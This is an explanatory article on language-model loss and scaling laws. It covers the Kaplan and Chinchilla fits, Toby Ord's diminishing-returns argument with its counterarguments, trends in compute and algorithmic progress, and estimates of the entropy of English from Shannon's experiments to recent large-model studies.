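# Language model loss and perceived progress in capability

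## What loss measures and how it falls with scale

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build it in two stages. During pre-training, they adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts a very large body of text as well as possible. During post-training, they shape how it answers questions and carries out tasks. The standard measure of success in pre-training is the loss, which is lower when the model's predictions are better. Loss falls slowly and very regularly as developers use more compute for training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

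Ten times the compute lowers the loss by a few per cent, about 4% under the formula that most of the field uses. Users have seen some improvements of that size as leaps and hardly noticed others. A 4% drop looks too small to explain the first reaction, and a steady 4% can't explain why the reactions differ. Part of the explanation is that most of the loss appears to be impossible to remove, however much a model is trained. The rest lies in the difference between predicting text and being useful.

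### From probabilities to loss

Models read and write text in tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted 4.3 characters per token in their web training text. Suppose a model reads the sentence "The tea has gone cold" one token at a time and gives each actual next token the following (invented) probability.

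| Token | Bytes, with the space before it | Probability the model gave it | Minus the natural log (nats) | Minus the base-2 log (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 3 | 1/8 | 2.08 | 3 |
| tea | 4 | 1/256 | 5.55 | 8 |
| has | 4 | 1/4 | 1.39 | 2 |
| gone | 5 | 1/16 | 2.77 | 4 |
| cold | 5 | 1/2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | | 12.48 | 18 |

The cross-entropy loss is the average of the fourth column, which is 12.48 divided by 5 tokens, or 2.50 nats per token. A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, equal to about 1.44 bits. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A token that the model considered certain would add nothing to the total, whereas "tea", which the model gave a probability of 1 in 256, accounts for 44% of it. Researchers compute the same average over far more text, which the model did not see in training. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this.

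Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so it carries the same information on a different scale. In the example it is about 12, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely options.

Loss per token depends on how the developers split text into tokens. Suppose another model splits the same sentence into seven tokens and gives the whole sentence the same probability. Its total loss is still 12.48 nats, but its loss per token is 1.78 nats, which looks much better even though the model predicts the sentence no better. Dividing the total by the length of the text in bytes removes this problem. Both models need 18 bits for 21 bytes, or 0.86 bits per byte.

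### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Suppose that 80% of writers who write "The tea has gone" continue with "cold", 10% with "off" and 10% with "missing". A perfect model would assign exactly those probabilities, but its average loss on this token would still be 0.64 nats, because the preceding text doesn't determine the next word. This unavoidable average loss is the entropy of the next token. If the model from the table assigns 1/2 to "cold" and 1/4 to each alternative, its average loss is 0.83 nats. The extra 0.19 nats, which comes from using the wrong probabilities, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

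The split holds in general. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, and sum over the possible next tokens x:

cross-entropy = −Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The term −Σ p log p is the entropy, which does not depend on the model. The last term is the divergence, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Because the divergence is an average, a bad model can have a lower loss than a perfect one on a particular token. When the writer uses "off", the model in the example has a loss of 1.39 nats and the perfect one 2.30, but the perfect model has the lower average loss over many sentences. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, interpret the divergence as a measure of how easily one could distinguish the model's output from real text.

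For running text, the loss is still exactly the sum of the entropy and the divergence when each is averaged over everything that can precede a token, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) adds that as the divergence shrinks to zero, the loss falls to the entropy rate of the text, which is its average unpredictability per token, and no further. Because nobody knows the true probabilities of English, a developer can measure the sum but can't directly measure either part. Researchers have to infer the parts from how the sum falls as models grow.

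### Two laws

Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, made the first systematic study of that fall in language models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Whichever of parameters, data or compute was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law. For compute, spent in the best way they could find, the law is

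L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Each tenfold increase therefore takes off 11% of whatever loss is left, and the formula has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not go on, because language has some entropy. They also calculated that their own equations for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier.

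Some months later, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added the floor to the formula in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. For images, video and mathematics problems, they fitted a power law plus a constant. They called the constant the irreducible loss and the power-law term the reducible loss, and proposed that these estimate the entropy of the data and the model's divergence from it, respectively. This interpretation assumes an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the data distribution exactly. For language, they kept the pure power law because the losses of even the largest models at the time did not deviate from it enough to locate a floor.

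The version with a floor that the field adopted for language comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The group, at DeepMind, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues equate with the entropy of natural text; how far that equation holds is a question for the section on the entropy of language. The term in N is the penalty for a model of limited size, even a perfectly trained one. The term in D is the penalty for having seen limited data, once, in a limited number of training steps.

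Developers can also use the formula to decide how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed budget, a larger model must be trained on less data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of a tenfold increase in compute into size (5.5 times the parameters, 1.8 times the tokens). Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used about the same compute, with 280 billion parameters and far less data. Chinchilla did better on almost every evaluation, and the law has since been named after it.

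### A tenfold step, worked through

Put Chinchilla's own size and data into the formula, then multiply both by the square root of ten, so that compute rises tenfold.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP | ×10 |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | none |
| Penalty for size, A/N^α | 0.08 | 0.06 | −32% |
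| Penalty for data, B/D^β | 0.16 | 0.12 | −28% |
| Reducible loss | 0.25 | 0.17 | −29% |
| Loss | 1.94 | 1.86 | −4% |

The same step lowers the total loss by 4% and the part above E by 29%. E makes up 87% of the starting loss, so even perfect prediction would lower this model's loss by only 13%. Perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.5, or 7%. None of these percentages is the one true size of the step. Whether the returns are poor is a separate question, which the next section discusses.

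How far can one trust the figures? Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published constants fit them badly. Most of the trouble was rounding. The data exponent was really 0.2849, and writing 0.28 inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Even the unrounded constants fit somewhat worse than they should, by more than chance would explain, because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's group confirmed. The refitted law is

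L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

In the worked example, it gives a loss that falls from 1.97 to 1.92. The total falls by 3% and the reducible part by 34%, so the contrast between the two remains, but the floor shifts by more than the loss falls over a tenfold step.

Other checks give similar results. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15%, and that the choice hardly changes the fitted law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) are more critical in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. They see no theoretical basis for the formula, and they found that a small neural network fitted to the same data predicts held-out points with almost half the squared error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with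 a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts less accurately the further one extrapolates in compute. The constants are good enough for the arithmetic above and for rough comparisons between models of similar scale, but they are a poor basis for claims about the loss of a model a million times larger.

Researchers also have no agreed explanation for why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. One popular idea is that it comes from power laws in language itself, such as the frequencies of words. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained small models on random walks through networks that contain no power laws, the loss still followed one.

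### Power law, floor and logarithm

Loss falls with compute along a power law, although people often say that models improve "logarithmically". A logarithmic curve would subtract the same amount from the loss with each tenfold increase in compute. A pure power law instead multiplies the loss by the same factor each time, and if there is a floor, the factor applies only to the reducible part. The next table starts all three curves at Chinchilla's loss and gives them the same first step.

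| Tenfold increases in compute | Power law with a floor | Pure power law | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 1.80 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.22 |

After a thousandfold increase the pure power law and the logarithm are still only 0.01 apart, which no one would notice on a chart. The logarithm gives itself away in the long run, since it reaches zero after 27 steps and then goes negative, which a loss cannot do. (The last row is there for the shapes; nobody should read it as a forecast.)

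On ordinary linear axes, all three curves drop steeply and then seem to run flat, because each tenfold increase in compute takes up ten times as much of the horizontal axis as the one before. A curve that flattens on such a chart is therefore not evidence of a floor. With compute on a logarithmic axis and loss on a linear one, the logarithm is a straight line. With both axes logarithmic, the pure power law is straight, the logarithm bends downwards, and the power law with a floor bends towards the horizontal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, gives the usual remedy, which is to subtract the floor from the loss before plotting, so that the curve is again nearly straight. This requires knowing the floor, and over a short range of data a curve can look straight when it is not.

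Fitting a power law without a floor to a loss curve that has one makes progress look slower than it is. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted six Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, leaving out the floor cut the exponent nearly in half. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included a floor by fitting a power law plus a constant to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The fit accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code, but OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recovered the points from the chart and obtained an exponent of 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one, and the fit with a floor was almost perfect. In the same survey, nearly every study without a floor found an exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues did. Chinchilla's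 larger exponents conflict with that figure less than they seem to, because they describe parts of the loss above the floor, while Kaplan's describes the total loss.

Under both laws, lowering the loss takes large increases in compute. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior*, an essay in an AI newsletter, describes the loss as falling with a "quadratic" increase in compute, which taken literally would mean that halving the loss takes four times the compute. But with the Chinchilla constants, halving just the reducible part of the loss takes a hundred times the compute.

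### Loss, capability and perceived progress

Loss is an average over the tokens of some text, so a statement about a model's loss is incomplete without saying which text was used. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two different web collections by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the scores were plotted against loss on ordinary web text, one collection seemed to raise them sooner as loss fell, but when they were plotted against loss on computer code, the other collection did.

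Capability is what a system can do, as shown by success on tasks. Lower loss usually comes with greater capability, but the size of the gain varies a great deal from task to task. On a large sample of web pages, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a loss of 0.691 bits per byte for Gopher and 0.667 for Chinchilla, a fall of 3.5%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examinations in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. Its score was much higher than Gopher's in conceptual physics (67.2% against 49.4%), slightly higher in high-school physics (36.4% against 33.8%), and lower in college mathematics (32% against 37%). The drop in college mathematics may be chance, as the test is short, but nobody could have predicted the jump in conceptual physics from the loss. Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved smoothly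 enough to allow a forecast.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this at the outset. They compared the loss to the growth rate of an economy, which can be steady without indicating which technologies produce the growth.

Perceived progress is the difference between models that people report, show through their preferences in blind comparisons, or act on in their work. It depends on the person as well as the model. Someone whose requests the old model already handled will notice little improvement in a new one, even if its scores are much higher, while someone whose work was just beyond the old model's ability may notice a lot. People can also notice improvements that the scores don't show. The Interconnects essay observes that a larger model may match a smaller one on the standard evaluations and still be noticeably better at nuance and expression. The essay considers this difference measurable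 in theory but probably intractable to measure in practice.

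## Whether slowly falling loss means diminishing returns

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws, which AI companies present as good news, are evidence of very poor returns. He makes the argument in four steps in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025), on the website of the research organization Forethought.

1. In Kaplan's law for compute, the loss falls as compute to the power −0.05.
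2. Loss measures inaccuracy, so its inverse, a = 1/L, measures accuracy. Halving the loss doubles the accuracy.
3. Accuracy therefore grows as the 20th root of compute, and compute as the 20th power of accuracy (C = k·a^20). Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million.
4. Computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable. They often draw the line at costs that grow as some power of the goal, but the powers they meet in practice seldom exceed 3.

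Ord adds that the charts in Kaplan's paper make this easy to miss. Both axes are logarithmic, and the vertical one covers a far shorter range, so a fall in loss from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase in compute looks steep.

He also gives a history of OpenAI's models. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25, roughly 70 times as much at each step. People noticed both leaps, but Ord says that anyone who put 70 times the resources into something would hope to notice a difference, and that an approach which keeps needing such multiples would normally count as failing to scale. Under Kaplan's law, a 70-fold step lowers the loss by 19% and raises Ord's accuracy by 24%. (GPT-4 lies beyond the point where Kaplan's group expected the law to fail, so its figure is only a guide.)

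Ord calls progress in AI impressive over time but unimpressive per unit of resource. He thinks the early believers in scaling were right that a large company could afford thousands of times more compute than anyone had yet used, and that the result might be worth the price. He also allows that financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures. If financial returns grew faster than compute, marginal returns would increase, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

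### Is inverse loss a measure of quality?

The arithmetic in the third step is correct. The argument depends on the second, where Ord chooses 1/L as the measure of accuracy.

1/L is the natural measure of a language model's value for compressing text. A program that uses the model to compress text needs about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text, so the amount of text that fits on a disk is proportional to 1/L. Someone who wanted a language model only to save storage would get the returns that Ord describes.

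A thought experiment in the paper Ord relies on reveals a flaw in using 1/L to measure how good a model is. Kaplan and colleagues imagined adding random tokens to every text, which would raise every model's loss by the same constant. If that constant were 3 nats, two models with losses of 6 and 3 would then have losses of 9 and 6. The better model would go from being twice as "accurate" as the other to 1.5 times as "accurate", although neither model had changed. They suggested that the distance from the noise floor would be more meaningful, and that even a small decrease in this distance might be a significant gain in quality.

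Ordinary text also has such a floor. In the interview *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that halving the "error that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. But if the fitted floor is even roughly right, most of a large model's loss is not error, and halving the error takes only about a hundred times as much compute.

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results imply even worse returns to compute, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes. He is right about the total loss, which has a floor that no amount of compute can take it below. But the floor causes the bend, and each halving of the loss above the floor takes about the same multiple of compute as the last.

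The next table shows how many times the compute must grow to make each measure twice as good.

| Measure | Kaplan's law, starting at a loss of 6 | Kaplan's law, starting at a loss of 3 | Chinchilla law, starting at a loss of 1.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | impossible |
| Perplexity | 12 | 190 | impossible |
| Reducible loss | no floor in the law | no floor in the law | 100 |
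| Tokens needed to detect the model | no floor in the law | no floor in the law | 100 |
| Probability of a 100-token passage | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.2 |

Perplexity is an exponential of the loss, so it exaggerates differences at high losses. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, perplexity falls from 403 to 20. Ord's millionfold increase therefore makes the model twice as good when measured by loss, as he does, and twenty times as good when measured by perplexity.

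The row on detection uses Barnett and Besiroglu's interpretation of the divergence, which equals the reducible loss. In this interpretation, a judge who knows both the true probabilities of the language and the model's reads a text by a human, and rules out the model as the author once the odds against it reach 100 to 1. Each token adds the divergence, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, so the number of tokens the judge needs is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, divided by the reducible loss. That is 19 tokens for Chinchilla and 26 after a tenfold increase in compute.

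The last row is the probability that the model gives to a typical passage of 100 tokens. A tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's level saves only 0.07 nats per token, but over 100 tokens this adds up to 7.2 nats and makes the passage about 1,300 times as probable. Each of the first four tenfold increases raises the probability more than tenfold, so returns on this measure are increasing at first and diminish only later. Nobody buys a model for this number, though it follows from the loss by arithmetic. (How accuracy compounds over long tasks has a section of its own.)

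The figure of 100 depends on the fit used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, subtracted a floor from the losses of small models and found that the remaining, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093. They give the corresponding exponent from Hoffmann's group as −0.154. Halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times the compute with the first exponent and 90 times with the second.

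### Why the scale decides the answer

Loss ranks models of the same kind from worse to better, but it doesn't measure how much better one model is than another in any sense that a user or investor would care about. Any formula that rises as loss falls gives the same ranking, and depending on the formula, the returns to compute can shrink, stay level or grow. So "diminishing returns" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure of value.

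On every measure in the table except the last, an extra unit of compute brings a smaller improvement the more compute one already has, and Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their power laws imply diminishing returns. But this doesn't settle whether the returns in value are diminishing. For value to grow in proportion to compute, it would have to grow as the 20th power of Ord's accuracy, or as roughly the sixth or seventh power of the number of tokens in the detection test. The 20th power sounds absurd if one thinks of accuracy as an amount of value, but there is no reason to think of it that way.

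The newsletter AI Snake Oil makes a related objection to optimists who believe that scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence. It points out that scaling laws describe only perplexity, which hardly matters to end users, and do not settle what counts as a "better" model. The objection applies equally to anyone who infers poor returns from a slow fall in loss.

### Better algorithms and rising costs

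Developers also find ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Ord estimated that training compute grows 4 times a year and that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, so effective compute grows 12 times a year. He argued that better algorithms do not solve the problem, because they lower the constant in front of the formula but leave the exponent unchanged. He noted that computer scientists are not impressed by a smaller constant when an algorithm's computing needs grow too quickly.

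The analogy is weaker when the constant keeps falling. At a factor of 3 a year, the compute needed for a given loss falls 243-fold in five years. Experiments can also test whether better algorithms change the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew with scale and the exponent was different. When they removed several improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. Ord's claim that algorithms leave the exponent unchanged therefore seems to hold for those refinements but not for algorithms in general. The models were tiny, however, with at most 29 million parameters, so the estimates for large models rest on a long extrapolation.

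Current growth rates for training compute are higher than the ones Ord used. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and elsewhere it gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. At fivefold annual growth, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a millionfold increase takes between eight and nine.

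For algorithms and data together, the estimates vary enormously:

- Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which matches Ord's factor of 3, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14.
- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later models reach an existing level of capability with less compute, and arrives at the figure in its title.
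- Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

Ho considers the evidence weak. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. The estimates also measure different things. Much of the saving may come from better data, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues, and better data could change the slope of the curve.

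The two growth rates also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency of one recent type of Transformer grows by 63% a year compared with the LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. The 63% growth comes from running the same better algorithm at ever larger scale. Multiplying 5 by 3, or by 10, to get a yearly growth rate for "effective compute" can therefore count some of the growth in compute twice.

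None of this makes compute free, and here Ord's case doesn't depend on any scale for loss. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5 times a year, more slowly than compute because a dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year. If those rates held, a hundredfold increase in compute would cost about 36 times as much money and a millionfold increase nearly 50,000 times as much. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. (This includes the cost of running models for customers as well as training them.)

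Such growth also has physical limits. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, so the leading companies can keep up their pace only by taking a rising share of it. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to eventually depend on total production, and expects that speeding up production would take dramatic economic changes, with spending already near $1 trillion a year.

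### Money, time and preference

Revenue is the most direct measure of value, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI has published two charts showing its compute and revenue each tripling every year. In Tremlett and Ord (2026), *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ben West asks Ord whether this shows value growing as fast as cost. Ord replies that if compute caused the revenue, revenue would be directly proportional to compute, even though loss scales with compute to the power of only −0.05. He finds such a neat relationship hard to believe, and thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. The charts are consistent with both explanations.

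In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and they earned 16.1% more per minute. At that rate, doubling their earnings per minute would take about 45,000 times the compute.

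A second experiment, which Merali (2025) published under the same main title, covered more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. It produced a different answer for each measure:

| Measure | Effect of ten times the training compute |
|---|---|
| Time to complete a task | about 6% less, though chance could explain it (p ≈ 0.31) |
| Grade of the model's work without a human | 0.51 points higher on a seven-point scale |
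| Grade of the work of a human with the model | no change |

There were no returns on the last measure, because people who used the strongest models handed in worse work than those models produced alone. The returns in time saved look even worse than Ord's, since halving the time through compute alone would take more than eleven tenfold increases in compute. The models also differed in age and training methods, and participants used them through a plain chat window on tasks of under an hour, so these numbers may not apply to longer work with better tools.

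Even a small saving per person can be worth a great deal, because a developer trains a model once and can sell it to any number of people. If a million people each did 1,000 hours of such work a year at $40 an hour (invented figures), a 6% saving would be worth $2.4 billion a year. Value may also increase in jumps. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* considers the case of a $100,000 query that solves an open research problem on which a $100 query makes no progress, but leaves open whether such cases are real.

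A proper test of diminishing returns would take a series of models that differ only in training compute and assign them at random to people doing their normal work. Researchers could then estimate what the saved time is worth, or have users compare the models blind and say how much more they would pay for the larger one. Returns diminish if each extra dollar of training adds less value, across all users, than the one before. Even then, a developer should keep scaling as long as an extra dollar adds more than a dollar of value.

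## The irreducible entropy of natural language

How much of a model's loss is reducible depends on the lowest loss any model could reach. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated this minimum at 1.69 nats per token and equated it with the entropy of natural text. Researchers have been estimating that entropy since 1951, at first from people's guesses at the next letter and more recently from the losses of large models. The 1.69 figure is one of many estimates, which vary with the kind of text, the amount of context and the method.

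### Why the next word stays uncertain

The sentence about the tea could continue in several ways because the writer had a choice, which *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) calls a certain amount of free will. A writer also knows things that aren't yet in the text. Someone who writes "My sister lives in" has no choice about the next word, but a reader must guess among thousands of places. A model can learn from training that large cities are likelier than villages, but not where this particular sister lives.

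More context can sometimes reduce uncertainty about the next word. The word after "my sister lives in" is almost certain if the text mentioned her flat in Lisbon ten pages earlier. On average, extra context lowers the entropy or leaves it unchanged. An estimate of entropy therefore means little unless the kind of text and the amount of context are specified.

### Guessing and betting

Claude Shannon made the best-known estimate of the entropy of English in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He used an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, which would take 4.75 bits per character if all 27 were equally likely. He had earlier estimated about 2.3 bits from the statistics of sequences of up to eight letters. To include the effects of grammar and meaning over longer stretches, he had people read part of a passage and guess the next character until they got it right. From the number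 of guesses, he calculated that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character (reported in Teahan and Cleary, *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models*, 1996).

The range is wide because guesses show only the order in which a person ranks the characters, not how probable each one is. Suppose someone needs one guess in three-quarters of cases and two in the rest. If every context leaves two options with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the entropy is 0.81 bits per character. If half of the contexts leave only one option and the other half leave two equally likely ones, the number of guesses is the same but the entropy is only 0.5 bits. Shannon's formulas give these two values as the upper and lower bounds. The lower bound also assumes that people always rank the characters correctly, which they don't.

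In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney tried to narrow the range between the Shannon game's lower and upper bounds by replacing the human guessers with simple letter models whose entropy he could calculate. The true entropy lay 86% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one for a model with one letter of context, and 66% of the way for a model with five. He thought the figure would be lower still for a model that included words and grammar, and concluded that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits per character or less.

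Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet instead of guess, because bets reveal probabilities. The player starts with a capital of 1 and divides all of it among the 27 characters. The share on the correct character comes back multiplied by 27, and the player loses the rest. If the capital after n characters is Sₙ, the estimate is

H = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ

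A player who spreads the money evenly across all possible characters never wins or loses anything, so the formula gives 4.75 bits. The best long-run strategy is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities, which makes the estimate equal to the entropy, and any other strategy makes it too high. By combining the bets of several players, Cover and King obtained 1.25 bits per character, which corresponds to capital growing about elevenfold with each character.

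Debowski (2018) notes in lecture slides that both experiments used the same book, Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*. The familiar figure of about one bit per character for English therefore comes from a single text.

### Compression and large models

A computer can take the place of the player. A model can compress a text to about as many bits as its total loss on that text, so the compressed length per character is, on average, an upper bound on the entropy, provided the model has not seen the text before. Teahan and Cleary used a method that predicts each character from what followed the same few characters earlier in the text. Later predictors have lowered the bound considerably. For Wikipedia text, Badger and Neligeorge cite 2.58 bits per byte for the common program gzip and 0.85 for Transformers trained on fairly limited hardware. In plain English text, a byte is almost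 always one character. For excerpts from the Pile, a mixed collection of texts, they cite 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 and 0.54 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

The last two figures can be below Shannon's lower bound without contradicting it because they were measured on different texts. The Pile has been public since 2020. If the models were trained on some of these excerpts, their losses may be lower than the entropy, and so may not be upper bounds on it.

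Badger and Neligeorge look for a tighter bound by giving the predictor a short summary of the passage. A second network produces the summary from the whole passage, including the part still to be predicted. They add the size of the summary to the predictor's loss, so the total is still an upper bound. They report better compression than with ordinary Transformers, but their models had at most 250 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than DeepSeek V3.

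Entropy estimates depend heavily on the kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for Llama 3.3 70B on 925 Reddit stories. The paper assumes three to four characters per token, which makes this 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate and about twice the figures for the Pile.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to explain the number from how a story divides into parts. In their model, a text splits at random places into at most K chunks, and each chunk splits again in the same way, down to single tokens. The entropy of the model is the average information needed to specify every split. With K = 4, a text of 1,000 tokens has about 168 million possible first splits, so specifying the first split takes 18.9 nats. Adding up the information for splits at all levels gives about 2.5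 nats per token for long texts.

A test of whether real stories divide like this used language models to cut the texts into coherent chunks. The value of K that best fitted the chunk sizes was 2 or 3 for children's stories, 4 for the Reddit stories and 6 for modern poetry. The measured loss rose in the same order.

The trend is interesting, but it is hard to accept that the splits account for 2.5 of the 2.56 nats. They specify only the sizes of the chunks, not the words in them. If they accounted for that much, anyone who knew where a story divides could work out almost every word of it. Real stories probably divide much less randomly than in the model. Zhong and colleagues found that real chunks preserve grammatical clauses far better than random ones do.

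### Does the entropy level off as context grows?

Shannon thought that the entropy per character stopped falling at around 100 characters of context. In 1990 the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data fitted a different curve, in which the entropy falls in proportion to 1/√N for a context of N characters. On this curve, an entropy of 1 bit at 100 characters would fall to 0.1 bits at 10,000, and a book of a million characters would contain only about 20,000 bits of information, or 2.5 kilobytes. Each page would still add information, but less than the page before, and the entropy rate, which is the limit as the context grows, would be zero.

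Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with far longer contexts than a human experiment could use. They ran language models on passages of real text and calculated the average number of bits per character needed to encode the next token with each model after N characters. This code length is the loss at a particular context length.

They used three public models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they trained themselves on at least a hundred times less data than the others. For the main comparison, they averaged over 30,000 passages from C4, a large collection of cleaned web pages. Each passage was 4,096 tokens long, or 2,048 for their own model, which was the most it could take.

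At 100 characters of context, the code lengths were within Shannon's bounds. They kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, with no plateau in any of the four models. Beyond 1,000 characters, the three public models gave almost identical results. The fourth did somewhat worse and improved a little more slowly, but its curve had the same general shape. The lack of a plateau is compatible with an entropy rate of zero, but the code lengths fell much more slowly than the shorter contexts suggested, so the results don't support Hilberg's particular curve at these lengths.

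About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from tokens that became almost perfectly predictable as the context grew, and the rest came from a small improvement on the other tokens.

The code length for English Wikipedia also kept falling, but for poetry from Project Gutenberg it was much higher and seemed to reach a real plateau. The poetry passages were shorter, at 2,048 tokens or roughly 8,000 characters, and there were about a tenth as many of them. Scheibner and colleagues leave open whether the difference comes from the texts themselves or from the models' training data.

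They also tracked their own model during training. Its code length soon came close to its final value at short contexts but improved much more slowly at long contexts. Some of the reducible loss that remains late in training therefore comes from connections between distant parts of a text.

Code length is only an upper bound on entropy, and the bound could be looser at short contexts than at long ones, so code length could fall with longer context even if the entropy did not. Scheibner and colleagues therefore also looked for long-range structure without using a model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a given distance and calculated how much knowing one character helps predict the other. On C4 they found a small but significant dependence across thousands of characters. On Wikipedia it was weaker and seemed to drop off beyond about 1,000 characters.

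Such connections can exist without distant words affecting each other directly. A page that starts out about football is probably still about football 5,000 characters later, and each further sentence helps the reader identify the subject and style. If this were the whole explanation, the entropy would level off once the reader had fully identified them. Scheibner and colleagues calculate that this plateau would have to be below half a bit per character for web text.

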